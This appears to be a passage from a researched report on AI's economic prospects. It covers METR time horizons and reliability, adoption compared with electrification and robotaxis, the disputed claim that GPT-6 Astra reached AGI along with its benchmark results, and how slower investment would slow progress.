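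A 50% success rate is useful for tracking progress but too low for most jobs, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. When METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The gap is large because success falls off gradually as tasks get longer, so cutting the failure rate from a half to a fifth requires much easier tasks.

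The curve is a logistic one, and can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons give a k of almost exactly 1. The horizon for any success rate P is then simply h × (1 − P)/P, or a quarter of h at 80%, a ninth at 90% and a ninety-ninth at 99%. On this reckoning, a model with an even chance at an hour's work could be trusted 99 times in 100 only with tasks that take a person about 36 seconds.

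Toby Ord gets a similar result from a simpler assumption in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Neither formula is reliable at 99%, because a few badly written tasks would spoil a test of success at that level. But both imply that a system can do impressive tasks half the time long before it can do routine work unsupervised.

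Horizons have since grown much longer. In 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably. If the model's success curve had the same shape as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, its 80% horizon would be four hours and its 99% horizon just under ten minutes. Reliability improves along with capability, but the work a model can do without supervision is still a small fraction of what it can sometimes do.

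### What an unreliable worker is worth

A model that fails often can still be worth paying for if someone can catch its mistakes cheaply. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, which costs the employer $100. The model's attempt costs $3, in line with Redwood Research's estimate that a model costs about 3% of what a person would. An employee checks every result and redoes the task if the model failed. The average cost per task is then $3, plus the cost of checking, plus $100 times the chance of failure.

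| Model succeeds | Cost if checking takes 20 minutes | Cost if checking takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | $86 | $56 |
| 80% of the time | $56 | $26 |
| 99% of the time | $37 | $7 |

In this example, the model's work costs almost nothing, but the employer saves only 14% if the model succeeds half the time and an employee takes 20 minutes to check each result. Cutting the check to two minutes would save as much as raising the success rate to 80%. These figures hold only if the employee catches every mistake. The cost of a missed mistake depends on its consequences, and a wrong drug dose costs much more than a clumsy sentence in a memo.

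AI has spread so quickly among programmers partly because they can test code automatically in seconds and usually undo a bad change. A passenger in a driverless car cannot test a turn beforehand or undo it afterward, so Waymo had to reach very high reliability before it could sell any driverless rides. AI developers can start earning money at 80% reliability, which gives them customers much earlier in the march of nines. It also makes sales weaker evidence of reliability for AI than for driverless taxis.

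### More code, fewer extra products

Programmers are also the best-studied group of AI users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, adds that downloads did not rise to match.

One would expect a gap like this if AI speeds up only part of the job. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work on a new release, and that deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing take the rest. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), the whole release takes 77% as long as before, so the team can put out 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, output would rise by only 56%. These shares are illustrative and do not come from the study.

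The missing downloads are a separate problem. More software is worth little to its makers if nobody wants it, and people have limited time to try new apps. Releases may also be a poor measure, since a team might use AI to improve one product instead of releasing two. The study gives no reason to doubt that programmers find AI useful, but it suggests that their customers have benefited much less.

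About 22% of US firms were using AI by the summer of 2026, up from 18% some eight months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and in Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Older Census figures are not comparable because the Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and only about 10% said yes in the autumn of 2025. It then began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounts. The sudden jump in adoption between the two series mostly reflects the new wording.

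Four percentage points in eight months is steady growth, but much slower than Anthropic's revenue growth. Both can be true if most of the new money comes from firms that already used AI and now use far more of it. The survey also gives a firm of five people and one of 50,000 equal weight, and large firms are spending the most.

Large companies are not yet reporting more profit from AI. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task in many steps. But the share of companies that said AI had affected their operating profit at all stayed at 37%. Competition may have forced some of them to pass their savings on to customers, and others may still be paying to set up the systems. Managers also have to guess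 how much of their profit to credit to AI. Still, companies will not keep raising their spending on AI forever if most of them cannot see its effect on their profit.

### Why factories took 40 years to electrify

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, however quickly the models improve. They separate inventing new methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, in which people learn to use the products and organizations and laws adapt to them. Faster progress on methods does little to speed up the later stages, which depend on how quickly people can change their habits and institutions.

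"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a program from the medical software company Epic, designed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests, which amounted to a demonstration. When hospitals used it without its developers present, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

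One historical model is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without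 stopping them all.

To get those gains, factory owners needed new buildings as well as better motors. Owners whose old buildings still made money had good reason to wait until those buildings wore out. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design a factory around electric power. The large rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations.

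On this view, a company that gives its staff a chatbot without changing their jobs is like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shaft. The studies of programmers and the McKinsey survey are consistent with this comparison, but they could also mean that the product was less useful than its buyers hoped.

### Can agents skip the reorganization?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the main argument against this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepted that fitting early models into a business took much tedious work. But he expected developers to build a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new employee would, reads its documents, and uses the same email and software as everyone else, so the company would have to change very little. He thought adoption could therefore jump, with many firms skipping the weaker models and adopting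 agents as soon as they were good enough.

AI should spread faster than electricity did. An AI agent might help reorganize the workplace that adopts it, which electric motors could not do for factories. For example, it can write the program that connects two old databases or draft the instructions for a new procedure. Buyers also don't need a new building, and they can stop paying at the end of the month if the agent disappoints them.

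Driverless cars help show how much faster a technology spreads when it fits into the existing world. A robotaxi is close to a drop-in replacement for a taxi with a human driver. It uses the same roads, obeys the same signs and picks up the same passengers, so society had to change very little to accommodate it. Robotaxis still took 13 years to get from DARPA's mock city to a public service in one metropolitan area, because they were not reliable enough and the authorities had to be convinced. Fitting into the existing world therefore removes only one of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

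Waymo's later growth is more encouraging for Aschenbrenner. Once its cars worked well enough and it had permission to run them, its rides grew tenfold in under two years. If agents follow the same path, adoption in each occupation may look disappointing until they are reliable enough for that work, and then rise quickly. Programming, where work is easy to check, would come early. Jobs where an undetected mistake can kill someone, or where the law requires a licensed professional to take responsibility, would come much later.

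The 13 years need not apply to AI either. Waymo had to wait for a limited number of cars to drive enough miles on real roads to discover what its system got wrong. A software agent can attempt thousands of tasks at once in a simulated office, and a developer can send an improved model to every customer overnight. But a simulated office leaves out many of the awkward situations that arise in a real one, and those are usually the situations in which agents aren't reliable enough.

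For the companies financing AI, the speed of adoption matters almost as much as whether it happens. Google could wait until 2020 for its first public driverless service because the project was small compared with its advertising profits. Anthropic has to pay roughly half of its $895 billion in commitments before 2031. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did in factories, it could eventually transform most workplaces but bring in its revenue years after the bills are due.

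## What has followed the claim that AGI has been reached?

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But researchers disputed that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI never formally claimed that it had.

### What Brockman said and who agreed

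Brockman hedged, predicting that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time and adding, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Brockman left readers to decide for themselves but said, "I think we're there," according to The Washington Post, as cited in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

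OpenAI did not claim in writing that AGI had been reached. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned". Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) treats the claim as Brockman's personal view.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the idea two days earlier, in the podcast interview behind Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, but that declaring it would have no significance.

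Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious, writing on social media on 7 September that "AGI has arrived". His endorsement is weak evidence, because Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and he had already said in March that AGI was effectively here. Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today.

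Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus proposed a ten-point definition and said Astra met one or two of the points. He is right that a claim without a definition can't be checked, but others don't have to accept his definition. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do.

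There was no such dispute about whether Apollo 11 had reached its goal. The Soviet Union, which had the most to lose, accepted that Americans had landed on the Moon, and NASA officials agreed that this flight was the first to do so.

OpenAI could have offered better evidence. Its charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and the company has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left it out. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a version of GDPval with tasks from 44 occupations, and according to Live Science, Astra ranked well below the place its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had held. That ranking doesn't prove Astra is worse than human workers, but the evidence for OpenAI's claim is weakest on the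 criterion in its own definition.

### Two scores on one test

Brockman pointed instead to ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The model plays simple turn-based games it has never seen, without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. The score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. Models had done very poorly. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

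ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results, because the foundation ran the same model in two setups.

| | Standard setup | Setup with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to write for itself | Its hidden reasoning, with long sessions compressed to fit |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |
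| Scores across all reasoning settings | 17.5% to 62.7% | 96.7% to 99.9% |

The standard setup discards Astra's reasoning after every move, so it has to rely on its notes. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

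Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard setup. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. A fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still an enormous jump from 7.8%.

The higher score is fair, because a person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI says the settings were not designed for this test and better match real use, so 99.9% is probably the better guide to what a buyer can get from Astra. With these settings, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

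A smaller controversy also has a fairly innocent explanation. Live Science reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave the score as 98.6% and the published page gave 99.9%, which added to suspicions that the company kept rerunning tests until it got a score it liked. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, for different reasoning settings, and OpenAI says in its notes that it reports the best setting. OpenAI also changed its figure for how often Astra makes things up from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back, which is harder to excuse.

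ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and clear endings. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where Astra earned less than two-thirds of the available score. On that view, the test gives some evidence against Brockman's claim as well as failing to prove it.

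### When AGI was a term in a contract

Microsoft and OpenAI once needed an enforceable definition of AGI to determine when OpenAI had reached it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, partly for the right to use its technology, but their early agreements excluded AGI from that right.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors were entitled to receive. This was an odd way to define intelligence, but it made some sense in a contract because profit is easier to measure. A company with a quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion would struggle to argue that it had met this definition.

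OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. If the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to want the panel to reject the claim.

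The panel never had to rule, and on 27 April 2026 the companies announced another agreement that replaced the AGI clause with fixed dates, as The Decoder reported. In its statement on the Microsoft partnership, OpenAI (2026) presented the agreement as a way to get "long-term clarity". Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030. These terms apply however far the technology advances, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*.

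When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, his statement did not change anyone's financial obligations. He might have worded it more carefully if a share of OpenAI's revenue had still depended on it.

### New models, prices and customers

Astra brought large gains on some tests and almost none on others. The table uses figures from OpenAI's launch page, except for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which comes from the standard setup.

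| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 30.2% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 53.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

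OpenAI also charged much more for Astra than for its predecessor, raising the price from $4 to $10 per million input tokens and from $20 to $50 per million output tokens. Brockman argued that buyers should look at "the price per task", since an expensive model that gets the job right the first time can cost less than a cheap one that needs many attempts. He has a point, but the results vary. OpenAI says Astra completes software engineering tasks for about 57% less than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used roughly a third as many tokens on such tests, which at 2.5 times the price would save only about 17%. On general tests, Astra cost about 75% more per task, according to Live Science.

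On 17 November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and pausing some of its training over safety, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company promised slides, documents and spreadsheets that "read less like AI". According to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra, the model that supposedly began the AGI era, had gained 5.7 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, so the update was almost as large a step on this test. OpenAI also claimed that the new model beat Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest Fable model, by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. OpenAI produced these figures and chose which test to advertise, but they suggest that competition on price and quality continued much as before.

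The claim had no obvious effect on sales either. OpenAI's run rate in October was about $50 billion, roughly what it would have been if sales had kept growing at their third-quarter pace. Anthropic's sales also kept growing fast that month, so businesses did not desert it for OpenAI after OpenAI's president said he had AGI.

### Why three months cannot show a plateau

By October 1969, three months after Apollo 11, NASA's budget had been falling for three years, but the Moon program still looked healthy. NASA was preparing Apollo 12, which landed that November, and had not yet cancelled any of the later landings.

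AI funding also takes time to affect what customers see. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 advanced chips at its Stargate site in Texas, which had to be financed, built and equipped long before the launch. The models of autumn 2026 therefore mostly reflect earlier decisions. If investors lost interest in September, the effect on frontier models might not appear until 2027 or later.

Test scores are just as hard to read over a few months. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out, both scored below half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, which might well have looked like a plateau. Astra's successors can't improve much on 99.9%, so their scores will be flat whether or not the models get better. Because OpenAI paused some training for safety reasons, a quiet autumn would not have shown that money or ideas were running out.

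The evidence for a plateau would be more convincing if several developers released new models over a year or two and none did better on tests that still had plenty of room for improvement. The releases since September don't seem to fit that pattern, but there have been too few of them to rule out a plateau.

### Do the people paying care about the title?

Customers seem to care very little whether Astra is AGI. In a second page called *GPT-6 Astra*, published for businesses a week after the launch, OpenAI describes the model as "built for all the work businesses need to get done" and promises that they won't have to redesign their workflows first, much as Aschenbrenner predicted of the drop-in remote worker. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, likewise told business readers that Astra's ability to operate ordinary software might matter to them sooner than the talk of AGI. A law firm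 can test whether Astra is useful by giving it a few contracts to draft. The firm gains nothing from knowing whether the model is AGI, and if it drafts contracts well this month, the firm will want to use it next month too.

A declaration of AGI should have very little effect on the part of AI's income that comes from customers. Kennedy, by contrast, wanted the United States to reach the Moon first, which could happen only once.

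Investors may have been paying for something closer to Kennedy's goal of a moon landing. Fortune (2025) wrote that predictions of AGI helped justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing. Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising funds.

Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that AGI will make a company worth $10 trillion, and that otherwise it will be worth $300 billion. They should value it today at about $1.27 trillion. If the company then announces that it has AGI, but its profits turn out to be those of an ordinary software business, they may decide that it will never be worth $10 trillion. Its valuation would then fall by about three-quarters, to $300 billion, even if it kept all its customers.

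In this example, though, the disappointing profits cause most of the harm. Investors who doubt the announcement can keep hoping for AGI, and those who believe it will still look at the accounts. The industry had also been backing away from the term for a while. Altman was already calling AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to Gizmodo, and Windows Central later reported his suggestion that it might have "whooshed by". Investment in AI grew enormously over the same period, which suggests that backers were not investing mainly because of the term.

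OpenAI also has a new goal. Altman told Sources that people at the company talk less about AGI than about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". A new goal helps only if funders want it too. NASA proposed a large space station and flights to Mars in 1969, but the government would not pay for Mars.

Events since September do not settle how investors feel. OpenAI's disappointing funding round is consistent with declaring AGI not having made investors more generous, but falling share prices and growing losses could also explain it. Even the reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion was nearly 50% higher than March's $852 billion. Anthropic had less trouble raising money in the same weeks, so investors seem to have paid more attention to the two companies' accounts than to who had AGI.

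According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview in the summer, Altman said that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would be enough to pay for training. Even $1 trillion a year would be 20 times OpenAI's October run rate. Until revenue gets much closer to that, the company depends on people who believe that its best years are still to come, and that belief will be harder to sustain if its president says AGI is already here and the losses continue.

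## If investment fell, would AI stall or lose ground?

AI would probably improve more slowly even if investment only leveled off. Developers have made better models largely by spending several times more on each generation, and nobody can do that forever. But most users could keep using the models they already have, even after a severe bust.

### Why level spending would slow progress

A developer that spends the same amount on training every year should not expect the same improvement every year. Equal gains in performance have come from multiplying training compute, so each gain costs more than the last. Suppose a model needs four times as much compute to handle tasks twice as long. A developer that spends $1 billion one year, $4 billion the next and $16 billion the year after doubles the length of those tasks twice. If it spends $16 billion again in the fourth year, its next model will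 be about as capable as the last, apart from gains due to cheaper chips and better methods.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds that capital going to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI has grown by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 a year. It also illustrates why such trends have to end. If OpenAI kept hiring at its recent pace, it would have 32 billion employees by July 2047, about four times the world's present population.

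Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how efficiently a developer's methods use that compute. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The number β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Under the first equation, doubling the efficiency of a method has the same effect on the time horizon as doubling training compute. Under the second, finding that more efficient method also requires compute for experiments.

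From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and his co-authors derive from this that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will too.

Progress would continue more slowly if compute stopped growing. Methods have been getting an estimated 3.5 times more efficient each year. If β is 1 and experimental compute stays level, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year instead of multiplying. After five years, methods would be about seven times as efficient as at the start, compared with more than 500 times on the old trend.

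To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same training methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it leveled off a little among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the evidence as decisive because it covers only two families. The comparison also does not test the assumption that matters most here, that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits the search for better methods.

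A lasting drop in the growth rate delays progress much more than a one-time setback. The revised version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) starts from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, it would reach a month of work about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's horizon had been half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or about seven months. Halving the rate of doubling would instead add another 4.8 years.

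### How much would customers have to pay?

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of finance and real estate at Columbia Business School, estimates the cost of the current US expansion in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a September Brookings Institution conference. He starts with a single 200-megawatt data center campus, which costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment accounts for about $5.6 billion of that, buildings for $2.2 billion and extra power supply for $0.4 billion.

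He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. Total investment from 2025 to 2032 would be about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 would cost about $7.5 trillion, so more than a quarter of the money would go into data centers still unfinished in 2032. Railroads, the next most expensive buildout, took 2.2% of GDP a year in the late 1800s, according to CNA.

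The estimate changes quickly. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put the cost at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year, based on projects that companies had announced or planned but could still cancel. Most of the $10.3 trillion is probably still unspent, since the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.2 trillion, even including spending abroad and on things other than AI.

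The AI industry would need annual revenue of about $3.7 trillion by 2032 to give investors the return they expect, according to CNA's report on the paper. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with about $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Revenue would have to grow 37-fold in six years, or about 82% a year.

| Annual growth from $100 billion in 2026 | Revenue in 2032 | Part of the $3.7 trillion |
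|---|---|---|
| 20% | $300 billion | 8% |
| 40% | $750 billion | 20% |
| 60% | $1.7 trillion | 45% |
| About 82% | $3.7 trillion | 100% |

At 40% annual growth, which would be excellent for almost any large company, AI would not earn $3.7 trillion until 2037, five years later than investors planned. By then, many of the chips they paid for would be obsolete.

The starting point is already out of date. OpenAI's and Anthropic's October run rates totaled about $131 billion, and from there growth of 75% a year would be enough. Both companies have recently grown much faster than that, by about 50% a quarter, or fivefold a year. The required growth would be hard to sustain, though, because at 82% a year the industry would have to add about $80 billion of revenue in the first year and $1.7 trillion in the last. If prices also fell by 40% a year, as in Zhu's central estimate, customers would have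 to triple their use of AI every year to produce that growth.

If the US economy grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, $3.7 trillion would be about 9% of GDP by 2032. Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …* cites the same percentage from The Wall Street Journal and adds that Americans would then be spending as much on AI as on food. Sales abroad would reduce the amount American customers had to spend.

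In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor dcahn uses a simpler rule, doubling Nvidia's data center revenue to include buildings and other equipment, then doubling the result to leave a 50% margin for the cloud provider and the AI company. By this rule, one year's capex at the 2026 rate has to bring in $1.5 trillion from customers over its lifetime. Goldman Sachs projects that AI capex will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Doubling the 2031 figure for the margin gives $3.2 trillion, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's target. But this agreement is little evidence of demand, because each calculation starts from planned data centers or expected chip sales and works out what customers would have to pay.

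### What the spending says about expectations

Perhaps the companies know something outsiders do not. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses the companies' spending to estimate how much more productive they think AI has become. Similarly, if a bakery with four ovens buys seven more, a passer-by could infer that the baker expects to sell nearly three times as much bread.

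Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. If equipment lasts four years, that is enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. In the paper's forecast, the five companies spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. After allowing for replacements, this would give them about 2.7 times as much equipment as before. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so they must believe that its productivity has also risen by a factor of 2.7.

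The data behind this number are rough. About 44% of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, and no company had given formal guidance for that year. The $155 billion at the start of the calculation also includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, which made up most of it. Excluding them would make the implied AI boom larger.

Even with perfect data, this method can show only what managers appear to believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong, either because they are caught up in a bubble, as telecom companies were in the 1990s, or because each company is investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. Wachter and Wachter also have to assume that the companies are not, on the whole, destroying value, so citing their result as evidence that the spending is worthwhile would be circular. The same method applied to NASA's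 1966 budget might wrongly suggest that someone expected to make large profits on the Moon.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) says the five companies risk bankruptcy if their AI spending doesn't pay off. That seems too strong for most of them, because their older businesses still generate a great deal of cash. The danger is greater for Oracle, whose spending alone implies a 6.1-fold rise in productivity, compared with a 2.0-fold rise for Amazon.

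The paper also describes a case where investment falls sharply even though the companies were right. In its "moderate" scenario, AI has had one large jump in productivity and does not have another by 2030. The companies would then have all the equipment they wanted and would need to spend only $441 billion a year to replace what wore out, 60% less than the estimate for 2027. NASA's budget fell from 1966 for a similar reason. The paper gives this scenario a 25% chance, but that figure comes from assuming a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years.

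### Reasons to expect slower progress by 2030

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner was very optimistic about AI agents but argued that the current pace of progress could not last. Training had grown from something a research group could afford to a project for the world's richest companies. He thought these companies might build a trillion-dollar computing cluster by the end of the decade, after which their spending could grow little faster than the economy. Some of the gains from designing chips specifically for AI could also come only once. He therefore expected either AGI within the decade or much slower progress afterward.

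If AI investment started at 3.6% of GDP and doubled every year, it would exceed GDP in five years, which supports his claim.

Goldman Sachs' projection already implies that spending will grow much more slowly. Capex at the five large companies roughly doubled in 2026, but a rise from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion over five years is only about 16% a year. Cheaper hardware would partly offset this. If the same chips cost 30% less each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, flat spending would still buy about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. The table combines these figures with Whitfill and colleagues' finding that time horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate.

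| Annual spending on AI hardware | Growth in compute per year | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Continues recent trend | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Grows 16% a year | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Stays level | 1.4-fold | 23 months |

This is probably too optimistic about a downturn, because it assumes that research keeps its share of compute. A developer short of money would more likely cut research first and keep serving paying customers. Chipmakers might also improve their products more slowly if their largest customers bought less.

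Whitfill and colleagues made a forecast from OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them comes after compute growth slows.

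Those dates now look too late. METR's best estimate rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. That is four doublings in little more than a year, when the old trend would have produced about two. A month of work is now three or four doublings away, or about two years at the old pace and between four and five years at the 16-month pace in the table. If developers' research compute did not also grow unusually fast during those four doublings, the proportional rule is wrong or incomplete.

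The top developers have been taking a growing share of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total, but the leading developers together probably still use less than half of that total. They can keep increasing their compute quickly by taking over more of the rest. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds new capacity.

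In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing" sooner, from 2027. It is too early to check this, and the rapid gains of 2025 and 2026 do not contradict it.

Lenders were willing to fund AI expansion in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of loans for the project and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Investors even lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom, though they charged 8.5% interest on this riskiest part of the loan, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part.

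Loans like these would also keep some computing capacity arriving for months after investors lost interest in new projects. Anthropic leases the equipment for five years, and the lenders expected to pay out their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrived. But Epoch AI wrote before the market fell in November, and it expected larger loans to follow only if the developers and the market kept growing.

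### Could better methods replace more spending?

People with small budgets can find much better training methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. They have made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's report on a METR study. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, but called this figure very uncertain.

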